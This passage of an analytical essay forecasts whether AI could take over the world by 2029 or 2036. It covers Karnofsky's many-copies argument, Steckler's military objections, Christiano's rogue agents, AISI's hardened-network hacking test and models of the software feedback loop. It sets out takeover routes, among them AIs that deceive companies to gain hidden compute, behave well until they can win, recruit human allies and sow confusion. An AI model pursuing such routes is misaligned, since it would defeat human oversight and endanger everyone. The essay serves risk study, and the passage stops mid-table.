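Sotala's argument leaves open whether an AI would reach the necessary skill before an explosion had already happened. AlexMennen (2017), in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, considered which of two thresholds AI would reach first. An explosion starts once AI is sufficiently better than human researchers at building AI, and a decisive advantage comes once it is sufficiently better than humanity at getting what it wants from the world. Tasks vary widely in how hard they are for machines compared with people, so AlexMennen saw no strong reason to be confident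 that the explosion would come first. At the time AI was poor at programming AI, so that could be one of the last skills it learned.

AI has since become useful in AI research. Lifland and colleagues estimate that it already speeds up AI progress 1.7-fold, and nobody has shown that it is nearly as good at seizing power as it is at AI research. This makes AlexMennen's order of events less likely than it seemed in 2017. It is still possible, because AI could surpass human researchers without starting a feedback loop of accelerating progress.

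AlexMennen also described how a takeover without an explosion would differ. The AI would be ahead of humans by a smaller margin, so its attempt would more likely fail, and containing it would be more worthwhile. People could predict the danger better because the AI's abilities would not have jumped. Several AIs, possibly many, might gain the ability to overpower humans without being able to overpower one another. These differences make a successful takeover less likely, but some could make failed attempts more common.

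In 2019 Kokotajlo asked whether a single project could still gain a decisive advantage if AI progress was gradual and many projects took part. He started from Christiano's expectation that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that several times in the previous 300 years, the leading country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If technology moved 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years would give the same advantage as a 30-year lead had. Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project would have such a lead, because it could use everybody's public discoveries while keeping its own secret.

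Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in the argument. Suppose the world makes 100 discoveries a year and the leading project is 300 discoveries ahead, a three-year lead. If the pace rises tenfold, 300 discoveries amount to less than four months. The project would still need a three-year lead to win, which would now take 3,000 discoveries. Secrecy would widen its lead a little, but most of its progress would come from public discoveries that its rivals could use too. Kokotajlo concluded that, unless the project made a large share of the world's progress itself, keeping a three-year lead would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

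He still thought a company responsible for 30% of the relevant progress would probably get far enough ahead. But by then he found it more plausible that powerful AI systems in many places would join together against humans. That wouldn't require any project to have a long lead, and it could happen in the world of many AIs that AlexMennen described.

Kokotajlo's correction affects how much a software explosion matters. An explosion inside one company would help that company's project overtake all the others, because it could make a large share of the world's progress in a short time. It would help much less with a takeover by many AIs that have all become more capable than the people around them.

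### How far hardware could carry progress by 2036

Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence for this isn't statistically significant. Epoch AI notes that any slowdown may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, appears in the sales figures.

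Ten more years of 2.5-fold annual growth would multiply computing power about 9,500 times. Growth probably can't stay that fast for so long, because it would become too expensive. AI companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centres (Li and Bye, 2026, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*). Suppose they spend $500 billion now and each dollar buys 40% more computing power every year. Staying on the trend would then take about $9 trillion a year by 2031 and $165 trillion by 2036, which is more than the whole world now produces, so only an economy that AI had already transformed could pay for it.

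A more cautious projection would have growth slow after 2030. It also has to include software, which improves even without a software explosion. Greenblatt estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three to four each year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train the leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Combined with threefold software progress, this means effective compute has grown about 15-fold a year. The table compares that pace with ten years of ordinary progress on three hypothetical paths.

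| Path from late 2026 to late 2036 | Growth from chips | Growth from software | Years needed at the 2020–2026 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips grow 2.5-fold and software 3-fold a year throughout | ~9,500-fold | ~59,000-fold | 7.4 |
| Chips slow to 1.5-fold a year after 2030 | ~450-fold | ~59,000-fold | 6.3 |
| Chips slow as above, and software slows to 1.7-fold a year after 2030 | ~450-fold | ~2,000-fold | 5.0 |

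Ordinary progress over the next ten years would thus equal roughly five to seven years of progress at the recent pace. It would be slower than in 2020–2026 because developers can't indefinitely increase the share of the world's chips they use for their biggest training runs. Effective compute would still grow by about as much as from GPT-3 to GPT-6. The lowest row is the most realistic if chips do slow down, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. None of these paths includes a speed-up from AI doing the research.

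We can't tell from these totals whether AI would be able to take over by 2036. A thousandfold increase in effective compute may bring large new abilities in one field and hardly any in another. But anyone who thinks takeover-capable AI is nearly impossible by then without a software intelligence explosion must believe that an advance of this size would not be enough.

Hardware also limits how many copies of an AI can run at once. Greenblatt and Mallen point out that an AI could be clever enough to take over but lack the chips to run enough copies. That shortage is shrinking quickly. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

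Li and Bye estimate that the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models. Working nonstop, these agents would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents based on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. The estimate is based on expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, and delays in building data centres could postpone the chips' use. The comparison with employees also counts only hours, although the quality of agents' work varies. A more capable model might need far more computing power per copy, but even if it needed 100 times as much, the same chips could run at least hundreds of thousands of copies.

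### Whether any acceleration is still needed

Most of the routes don't require automated AI research. A developer could reach takeover-capable AI through ordinary progress, more chips, a single great advance or a lack of competitors. The one-time speed-up does require AI to do a large part of the research, but it doesn't require the feedback loop to compound.

The routes that need no automation look unlikely to produce takeover-capable AI before 2030. If chips and software keep growing at their present rate, the next three years will bring only as much progress as a little over two years did at the 2020–2026 pace. For takeover-capable AI to arrive by late 2029 without an explosion, AI would have to be fairly close to that level already, or a great advance or a large one-time speed-up would have to come soon. This supports those who doubt the shortest forecasts.

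By 2036, both kinds of route will have had time to work. On the middle path in the table, a single speed-up that tripled the pace of software research from late 2030 would raise the total from about six years' worth of progress at the recent pace to about eleven. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that researchers never run short of chips for experiments and that good ideas never become harder to find. Even half the gain would add more than two years' worth of progress.

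So the argument shows that a takeover by 2036 doesn't require a software explosion, whether or not it compounds. The argument is weaker for a takeover soon after AI first matches human experts. Ordinary progress could take years to get from that level to AI capable of takeover, unless the gap is small or AI labour speeds up the research at least once.

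## How much capability and reach a takeover requires

Ordinary progress could take months or decades to get AI from human level to the level needed for a takeover, depending on how far apart those levels are. If a great many AIs about as capable as human experts could defeat humanity, a company might close the gap by running more copies, and the takeover would not need a software intelligence explosion. If only AI far more capable than any human could do it, a fast takeover would require some way to develop that AI quickly, and a software intelligence explosion is the main candidate.

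An AI also needs reach, meaning access to the computers, money, machines and people it can act through. It might seize that access, or people might provide it through diffusion, the spread of AI into ordinary use in firms, governments and infrastructure.

Bensinger and colleagues think the danger comes from AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including economic, scientific and military ones. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, thinks much less capability would be enough for a takeover.

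### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argued that AIs no cleverer than people could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of humanity. He asked readers to imagine a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans, comparable in size to Earth's, living on another planet and trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He reasoned that anyone who would worry about these humans should also worry about AIs without bodies.

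The numbers come from the difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. A company trains a model once, with an enormous amount of computing. Running one copy takes far less, and the company still has the chips. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra on how much computing human-level AI might need, and adjusted them for AI that arrives around 2036. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ operations and that one copy would need 10¹⁴ operations per second to run:

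10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computing power used to train the model could run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the US armed forces with their reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Working nonstop, they would put in as many hours as well over a billion full-time employees. If the training run had lasted 100 days, the same chips could run more than a billion copies at once.

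The result depends heavily on both inputs. The first row of the table uses Karnofsky's figures, and the other rows give the result if one or both figures are wrong.

| Operations to train the model | Operations per second to run one copy | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | ~300 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁶ | ~3 million |
| 10²⁷ | 10¹⁴ | ~300,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 10¹⁶ | ~3,000 |

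A huge population of AI copies is more plausible in 2036 than in 2028. In 2021 a dollar bought roughly 10¹⁷ operations, so Karnofsky's training run would have cost $10 trillion. If each dollar buys 40% more computing every year, the cost falls to about $2 trillion in 2026 and $65 billion in 2036. A company that built human-level AI in the next two years would have to use much less computing than that run, and the chips used for training would then run fewer copies unless each copy also needed less computing to run.

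Other estimates still give large numbers at an early date. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who heads Anthropic, expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He bases this on the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027. Taken at face value, this equals at least tens of millions of people working at normal speed, though he notes that slow software or the physical world may hold the copies back. Li and Bye's numbers are similar, but they cover all the world's new chips and apply to today's models.

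Karnofsky treats his figure of 300 million AI copies as a starting point. The AIs could earn money and rent more hardware, which might bring their number into the billions. They could also find ways to run more copies on the same chips, and those copies could find further ways. This second kind of growth is a software feedback loop, so his argument is not wholly independent of a software intelligence explosion. But neither the initial copies nor those run on rented hardware depend on one.

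Karnofsky leaves out the question of motive and assumes that humans, for some reason, keep building AIs that work together to overthrow them. His argument depends on that cooperation. A common objection is that many companies and governments would have powerful AI, so no single system could defeat the rest. Karnofsky answers that if the AIs are all on the same side, only their total strength against humans matters. If they aren't, a government attacked by 100 million hostile AI copies could use its own AIs against them, and the defenders might have the advantage in numbers.

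He also assumes that a large supply of expert labour turns into power. Some of it surely would, because software and financial trading need little besides skill and computing. This is less certain in science, because the number of researchers has grown enormously since the mid-twentieth century without a comparable acceleration in discovery, and many experiments can't be sped up.

### Power stations, factories and armies

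People could respond to a hostile population of AIs by shutting down or attacking the few areas where most of its servers stand. Karnofsky agrees that this would make a takeover harder. The AIs would need a safe place to run before their intentions became obvious. He thinks they could get one through human allies, who would own the property on paper, or by deceiving a company about what its own servers were doing.

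Karnofsky doesn't think it would be safe to run only a few copies. An AI that escaped into a world full of chips running no human-level AI would have hardly any competition for them, a situation he describes with the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Still, such an AI would start with a handful of copies and would have to acquire nearly everything else without anyone noticing. That is a harder task than the one facing AIs that people have already installed throughout the economy.

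Even a data centre that nobody could switch off would need people to do more than run the power stations in Sotala's example. It would need spare parts and eventually new chips, which come from factories with suppliers in many countries. An AI could pay, deceive or threaten the workers into continuing, but they would keep some power to refuse, and governments could freeze its money or blockade its territory. The AI could instead replace the workers with machines, but this would take time. The F-35 fighter, for example, took about fifteen years to go from its first designs to large-scale production. Greater intelligence would speed up design more than construction, transport and testing.

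Armies are a separate obstacle. Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, sees three ways AI could get around them: taking control of existing weapons, building its own, or getting political and military leaders to order their forces to stand down. He thinks people underestimate how difficult each would be. The United States has more than 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad in about 80 countries and territories. Their equipment is mostly under physical guard, operated by people and disconnected from the internet. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

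For AI to seize the arsenal, the military would first have to replace much of it with machines that AI can operate. Today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots and run narrow programs, and crews still have to power them on or load them onto catapults. The military has also been slow to adopt proven technology. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019.

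Steckler concedes that no single obstacle is insurmountable, but he considers a takeover improbable because so many unlikely things would have to happen together. Probabilities do multiply along any one path, so a path that needs four things to go right for the AI, each with a 60% chance, has a 13% chance of succeeding. Steckler's three paths are alternatives, however, and if they were independent and each had a 13% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 34%.

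The steps also aren't independent, because an AI clever enough to overcome one obstacle is more likely to overcome the next. Simply multiplying the probabilities of each step therefore underestimates a superintelligence's chance of success. Steckler's reasoning is stronger against AI that is only about as capable as people, because every step stays difficult for such an AI. It is therefore a good objection to Karnofsky's argument in the near term, while armies and factories still look much as they do today.

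### Whether people would hand over the power

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and to spread most slowly where mistakes can kill people. Laboratories may produce new abilities quickly, but firms have to find uses for them, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. If they are right, AI will have little control over power grids, hospitals or weapons for a long time, however capable it becomes.

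The AI Futures Project replied in *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* with evidence that people adopt AI quickly even in serious work. One 2024 survey found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. In another, 62% of programmers already used it to help write code. In response to the idea that such uses don't matter because they aren't critical to safety, the group cited news reports that the Trump administration had plausibly used AI to work out its tariffs on different countries.

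These figures measure how many people use AI, not how much AI controls. A lawyer who drafts contracts with ChatGPT can go back to drafting them alone. But the figures do show that adoption can be very fast when individuals can decide for themselves, while Steckler's examples come from an institution that has to buy equipment, test it and train people to use it. The tariff story, if true, fits the pattern of individual adoption, since an official can ask a chatbot for policy advice without a procurement programme.

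The slow adoption of AI in weapons and power stations may offer little protection against an AI that gains influence by advising the people in charge of them. But influence is weaker than control, because those people can ignore the advice, and an army might not obey an order that made no sense to its officers.

Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. AI would take part in high-level decisions at companies and perhaps operate large numbers of vehicles, robots and military drones. In his scenario the AIs mostly behave well in the meantime, since good behaviour gets them more copies and more responsibility. He compares them to a population that doesn't revolt until it sees a real chance of winning. A few systems would misbehave and get caught, but he doubts the world would stop using AI because of them.

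After a slow handover of the kind Cotra describes, the AI already operates much of the army by the time it acts, so it doesn't need to outfight the army of 2026. This requires AI to be deployed widely enough to have real control. Steckler thinks removing the physical bottlenecks would take substantial time, during which people would become more alert to the risks of AI.

Firms and governments might take back the jobs and weapons they have handed to AI, but incentives could also discourage them. A firm that has dismissed the staff who used to do a job finds it expensive to take the job back from AI, and a government may hesitate to disarm its drones while a rival keeps its own. Both sides of the dispute agree that this handover takes years, so it matters much more for 2036 than for 2029.

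### Christiano's account

The rogue agents in Christiano's scenario first take control of the company that built them. Häggström compares this stage to a much larger version of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company.

In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano explained why a government might struggle to respond (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He said that an AI working against a company or a government could recruit human allies, set groups with conflicting goals against each other, and make it hard to see who was responsible. If a government took dramatic steps to shut AI down, he said, an ordinary person might not be able to tell whether AI had caused the trouble or whether the government or the technology companies were abusing AI.

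This partly answers Steckler. An AI that couldn't defeat 2 million troops might not have to if their commanders disagreed about whom to fight. Deepening an existing disagreement may also take much less skill than inventing a new weapon, and large numbers of human-level agents might manage it. But confusion delays a response without giving anyone lasting control. While people argued, the AI would still have to secure the electricity, chips and labour it depended on. Human allies would also be a risk, because they can change their minds, ask for more or report what they know.

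Christiano also thinks people would have little time. Gibbs reports a scenario in which AI goes from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. He told the audience that the brakes on AI development may already be inadequate. Few institutions change how they work in a few months, so in that scenario the AI would gain little reach through diffusion and would have to rely on its own ability.

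He thinks it could, even if its developers had trained it entirely inside a data centre. Skeptics doubt this because success at simulated tasks often doesn't carry over to the real world. A robot that walks perfectly in a simulation may fall over on gravel, and an AI that had practised only on computer tasks might likewise misjudge a general, a union or a power company. Patel and Christiano discussed this gap and considered the claim that a superintelligence would be good at learning from real-world experience. If so, after its release or while its developers were using it, it could make up for some of what its training lacked.

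The claim is more convincing for superintelligence than for the human-level AIs in Karnofsky's argument. A system far better than people at nearly everything would presumably be better at learning an unfamiliar job. A human-level system might need months or years of practice, as people do, and some of its early mistakes would be visible. So Christiano's scenario shows how a takeover might succeed with little prior diffusion, but only if AI is far more capable than people, which he expects an explosion to bring about.

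### Breaking into a protected network

Most of these accounts include some hacking to escape a company's control, obtain more computing power or interfere with a government's response. A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, provides direct evidence about this component.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, without human help. In April, another model had become the first to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to build and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to hold for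 much longer.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin reports that the institute considers the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models at its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. The models were given only a goal and had to work out the method themselves. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations.

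The conditions favoured the attacker. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them:

- The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't describe what a member of the public could do with them.
- Automated protection was running, but no security team, human or AI, was watching the network or responding to the attack.
- A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.
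- One of Windows's protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, had no real users and didn't use cloud services, unlike those of most organisations.

Of these conditions, the missing safeguards matter little for a takeover, because an AI acting against its developers might have found a way around them, but the lack of defenders matters a great deal. An AI attempting a takeover would have to keep its access for weeks or months while people and other AIs tried to remove it. The test ended once a model obtained one administrator's credentials, and the models didn't have to hide, keep control of the network or use it to gain anything outside it.

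The result also has no bearing on the physical obstacles. If Steckler is right about how much military equipment is offline, even perfect hacking would leave most of it under human control. Defences may also improve as attackers become more capable, since organisations can use the same models to find their own weaknesses before attackers do.

Within eight months, AI went from first beating a weakly defended network to reliably beating a hardened one. AI was already helping with AI research by then, but no company had automated that research, and AI had not made anything like ten years of progress in six months. At least one skill that a takeover would probably need has therefore reached a high level without a full software intelligence explosion. Other such skills, like managing a supply chain under attack or keeping human allies loyal, may be much harder to train, because nobody can rerun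 them dozens of times in a simulated network and score the result.

### Where to set the threshold

Because so much depends on how the rest of the world responds, forecasters need a definition of takeover-capable AI that includes that response. Greenblatt and Mallen proposed testing whether an AI would have a better than 25% chance of success if nobody else had powerful AI. This leaves out an important part of the response, other people's use of powerful AI. The test also counts takeovers with human partners and takeovers by a stronger AI that an escaped AI had built.

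One commenter objected that existing AI might already pass. If a leading AI company, or China, knew that nobody else would ever have powerful AI, it could develop its own at leisure and end up with a huge advantage over everyone. It might well have a better than 25% chance of taking over, but that would be mostly because its rivals had no AI, and today's models would have contributed little.

The commenter suggested asking instead when it would be catastrophic for an adversary to steal a model, or for a power-seeking AI to operate outside human control. "Catastrophic" could mean, for example, that the theft at least doubled the risk of a takeover. Greenblatt agreed that his notion was "problematic" but found these alternatives even harder to reason about.

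He then offered another definition, under which AI is takeover-capable once plausible measures by known human institutions, taken within a few months, would no longer be enough to prevent a plausible takeover. AI could meet this definition either by being able to take over by itself or by enabling a group of people to seize power almost at once and then resist any countermeasures. Rogue agents inside OpenAI wouldn't qualify if outsiders could still stop them by forcing the company to improve its security.

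This excludes today's models more clearly, but it drew a further objection. If no other country could build powerful AI, it is unclear what anyone could plausibly do within a few months to stop China from eventually taking over, since China could build its own supply chains and put its factories and data centres underground. Either delaying a takeover has to count as preventing it, or "plausible" has to cover some extremely drastic measures.

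The definition affects the estimates of 75% and 60% that Greenblatt and Mallen gave for takeover-capable AI without a surge in chip production. If existing models already met the first definition, the true figure would be close to 100% and almost useless for judging danger. The revised definition is harder to meet, so both estimates should probably be lower under it.

Under the revised test, the threshold also changes over time. An AI would fail if it relied on power stations run by people who could cut off its electricity within a few months. The same AI might pass ten years later, once machines ran the power stations. In 2029, AI will probably face infrastructure and armies much like today's, so it would need either overwhelming superiority, which is hard to reach that soon without an intelligence explosion, or a lot of willing human help. By 2036, people may be running enough copies of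 AI, and may have given it enough control, that a smaller advantage would suffice.

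## Whether AI research would speed itself up

If an AI in 2029 would need overwhelming superiority to take over, then a takeover by that date depends largely on how fast AI improves once it does AI research itself. Better AI would do more and better research, which would bring the next improvement sooner. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each one takes more work than the last. Progress accelerates only if better AI speeds up research by more than the added difficulty slows it down.

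### A simple model of the loop

Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a developer gets from each chip. Let E be all the research effort that has gone into that software so far. Suppose that:

S = E^r

The exponent r, the returns to software research, is the number of times S doubles for each doubling of E. If r is 2, doubling the total effort makes software four times as good. If r is 0.5, total effort has to quadruple to make software twice as good.

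While people do the research, effort grows about as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, effort depends on the software. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort flows in at a rate proportional to S. The length of each doubling follows in three steps:

1. For S to double, E must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.
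2. Software is twice as good during each doubling as it was during the previous one, so effort flows in twice as fast.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

When r = 1, the extra effort and extra speed cancel out, so software improves at a steady exponential rate. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

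| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Second and third doublings | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 12 and 24 months | ~510 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 7.1 and 8.5 months | ~12 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 and 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 5.3 and 4.8 months | ~3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 4.2 and 3 months | ~20 months |

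At r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take about 20 months in total (6 ÷ (1 − 0.71)). After the tenth doubling, the infinitely many that remain would have to happen in less than three weeks.

No real system could do that. Any task needs some minimum amount of computation, however clever the program, so S has a ceiling. Experiments and training runs also take time, so a loop that depends on them can't complete a cycle in a millisecond. At best, the formula describes the early part of an explosion, and the returns must eventually fall below 1.

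Values of r on either side of 1 are also hard to tell apart at first. Three doublings take about 22 months at r = 0.8 and 16 months at r = 1.2. A noisy measure of progress could easily hide that gap, which grows to nine years after ten doublings.

### Forethought's estimates

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated the returns to research effort, r, from historical data in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). When software and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. They measured software growth by how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls, and used the number of researchers in the field as a stand-in for effort.

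The answer depends a good deal on which software is measured. The efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models, it doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a language model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months after November 2021, partly because hardware got cheaper and profit margins got thinner. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of about 6 months for language models. If research effort had doubled every 12 months (an invented figure), a 6-month doubling time would give r = 2 and a 16-month one would give r = 0.75.

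They concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so the loop would probably accelerate. Their measure has errors in both directions. It tracks how much more efficiently software does old tasks, so it leaves out new abilities, such as following instructions. Including those would raise r. But researchers also had a growing supply of chips for experiments over those years. If some of the progress came from the extra chips, measuring research effort by the number of people overstates the researchers' contribution and makes r too high.

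A second paper, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, asked how much progress the loop would produce. It starts when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour. The company's stock of chips stays fixed, and nobody pauses for safety checks or legal advice. Davidson and Houlden then ran many simulations with different values for three main quantities:

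- Software progress speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32 as soon as the AI researchers start work, with a median of 8.
- The returns r lie between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Progress keeps accelerating after the first boost in about 60% of cases.
- Software can improve by a factor of between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ before it reaches its ceiling.

They adjusted their range for r to allow for the shortage of chips and for AI researchers becoming cleverer over time. Their model also includes a penalty for parallel researchers duplicating one another's work. With this penalty, each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where a smaller p means a heavier penalty. If p were 0.5, this ratio would be 0.84 at r = 2, compared with 0.71 without the penalty.

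To represent the ceiling on software improvement, they subtract a fixed amount from r at each doubling until it reaches zero. In a middling case, where r starts at 1.2 and software can improve 10¹⁰-fold, r drops below 1 after five or six doublings. Progress would therefore accelerate until software had improved about fortyfold, then gradually slow. Much of the speed in such a run comes from the initial boost.

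The simulations gave these results:

| Progress, measured in years at the recent pace | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | ~60% | ~40% |
| At least 10 years | ~20% | ~10% |

In the model, half of a normal year's progress comes from extra chips, so fitting three years of progress into one year with software alone takes six years' worth of software improvements. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't have much confidence in the exact numbers. They are least sure about the ceiling.

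The 60% chance of three years' progress in one year includes some cases that are not explosions. If the first boost were large enough, progress could be that fast even with r somewhat below 1, before it slowed down. Someone who expects r to be below 1 therefore can't rule out a very fast year on that ground alone. A forecaster worried about takeover might not care about the difference, since the AI would be just as capable at the end of the year.

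Despite his doubts, Erdil may be no more skeptical of a very large explosion than Forethought is. He loosely described an explosion as ten years of progress in six months and gave it a 10–20% chance within three years. Davidson and Houlden give almost the same chances of ten years' progress, about 10% within four months and 20% within a year, but they assume that AI has already automated all of AI research. If full automation by late 2029 has a 50% chance, their figures imply a 5–10% chance of the explosion Erdil described. His own estimate is higher, though he may have had something milder in mind when he gave it.

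Skeptics and believers also draw on some of the same data. Both Forethought papers rely heavily on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, yet Besiroglu finds an intelligence explosion implausible. Erdil and Barnett argued in 2025 that a software explosion would not last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, while Davidson and Houlden expect it to last for at least several such improvements. They disagree mostly about whether returns measured in the past, when the numbers of people and chips were both growing, would hold if only AI labour grew.

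### The shortage of chips for experiments

AI researchers rarely know whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it. If the number of chips stays fixed while the number of researchers grows a hundredfold, each researcher gets a hundredth of the computing power. Researchers could think about their experiments for much longer but would have to wait to run them.

A common way to represent this is to multiply labour, L, by computing power for experiments, C, with an exponent on each. In his exchange with the commenter who thought his estimates too high, Greenblatt used a weight of 0.6 for labour and 0.4 for computing power:

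research input = L^0.6 × C^0.4

With C fixed, doubling the labour multiplies research input by 1.5. Ten times the labour multiplies it by 4, and a hundred times by 16. Better software therefore increases research by less, and the ratio of each software doubling time to the one before changes from 2^(1/r − 1) to 2^(1/r − 0.6), where r is still the value when labour and chips grow together. If r is 2, each doubling on fixed chips takes 0.93 times as long as the one before, instead of 0.71. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. Forethought's median of 1.2 already includes a correction of this kind, so applying the weights to it would make the correction twice.

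Greenblatt puts the chance that a software explosion is feasible at roughly 50%, after accounting for the shortage of chips. A shortage this severe weakens the feedback loop in AI research but may not stop it.

The formula may still overstate how much extra labour can speed up research, since it lets labour make up for missing chips without limit. There may instead be a cap, because once every chip is running the best experiment anyone could design, more researchers add nothing. Whether there is a cap depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Davidson and Houlden set it to 1, which gives the formula above, and acknowledge that this is an important assumption. If labour and chips start with equal weights and the elasticity is 0.8, unlimited labour can raise research input at most 16-fold. If it is 0.5, the limit is twofold, and hardly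 any explosion is possible without more chips.

Davidson and his co-authors have several replies to the objection, one of which is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that quality. Eth and Davidson point out that such gains have come steadily in the past, so the number of possible experiments would grow even if the number of chips did not.

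This reply works best for experiments that researchers can run on small models. Some methods look good at a small scale but fail in the largest training runs. A run that uses a tenth of a company's chips will always use a tenth of them, however efficient the software becomes, because the company will want to use the efficiency gains to train a better model. Experiments that need less compute would help most if AI researchers learned to predict the results of large runs from small tests.

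Another reply is that companies waste much of their computing power today, and abundant labour could reduce that waste. AI researchers could design smaller experiments, choose them more carefully and catch bugs before a run. *AI 2027* goes through such savings one at a time and estimates that an AI matching top human programmers would speed up research 5-fold, and one matching the best researchers 417-fold. The gap between those figures comes largely from research taste, which is hard to measure and is left out of the simple formula.

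Davidson and Houlden also cite researchers who told the *AI 2027* team that they would make progress about 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. In the formula above, a 40% slowdown corresponds to a weight of about 0.2 for computing power, while Greenblatt's weight of 0.4 gives a slowdown of about 60%. The researchers' answers are informed guesses, since probably few of them have worked for long with so little computing power.

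Greenblatt and Lifland have suggested considering an AI company that kept all its chips but had one-thirtieth as many researchers, each thinking one-thirtieth as fast. If progress would then almost stop, labour matters a great deal, and adding more should speed research up. But adding labour would help less than removing it would hurt, because the first competent researcher to use a cluster of chips adds far more than the thousandth.

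Training time is a separate obstacle. If each new generation of AI takes three months to train, the loop can't complete a cycle in three weeks, even with brilliant researchers. But a company could spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter training runs instead of better models. Davidson and Houlden tried this in a version of their simulation and got much the same overall results. Many improvements, such as better tools around an existing model, also need no new training run.

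### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best available evidence comes from the partial automation of AI research. The forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 rely heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks between August and October, a METR team equivalent to two or three full-time employees studied Anthropic from inside. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. It did not try the unreleased models.

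Their main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. They compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
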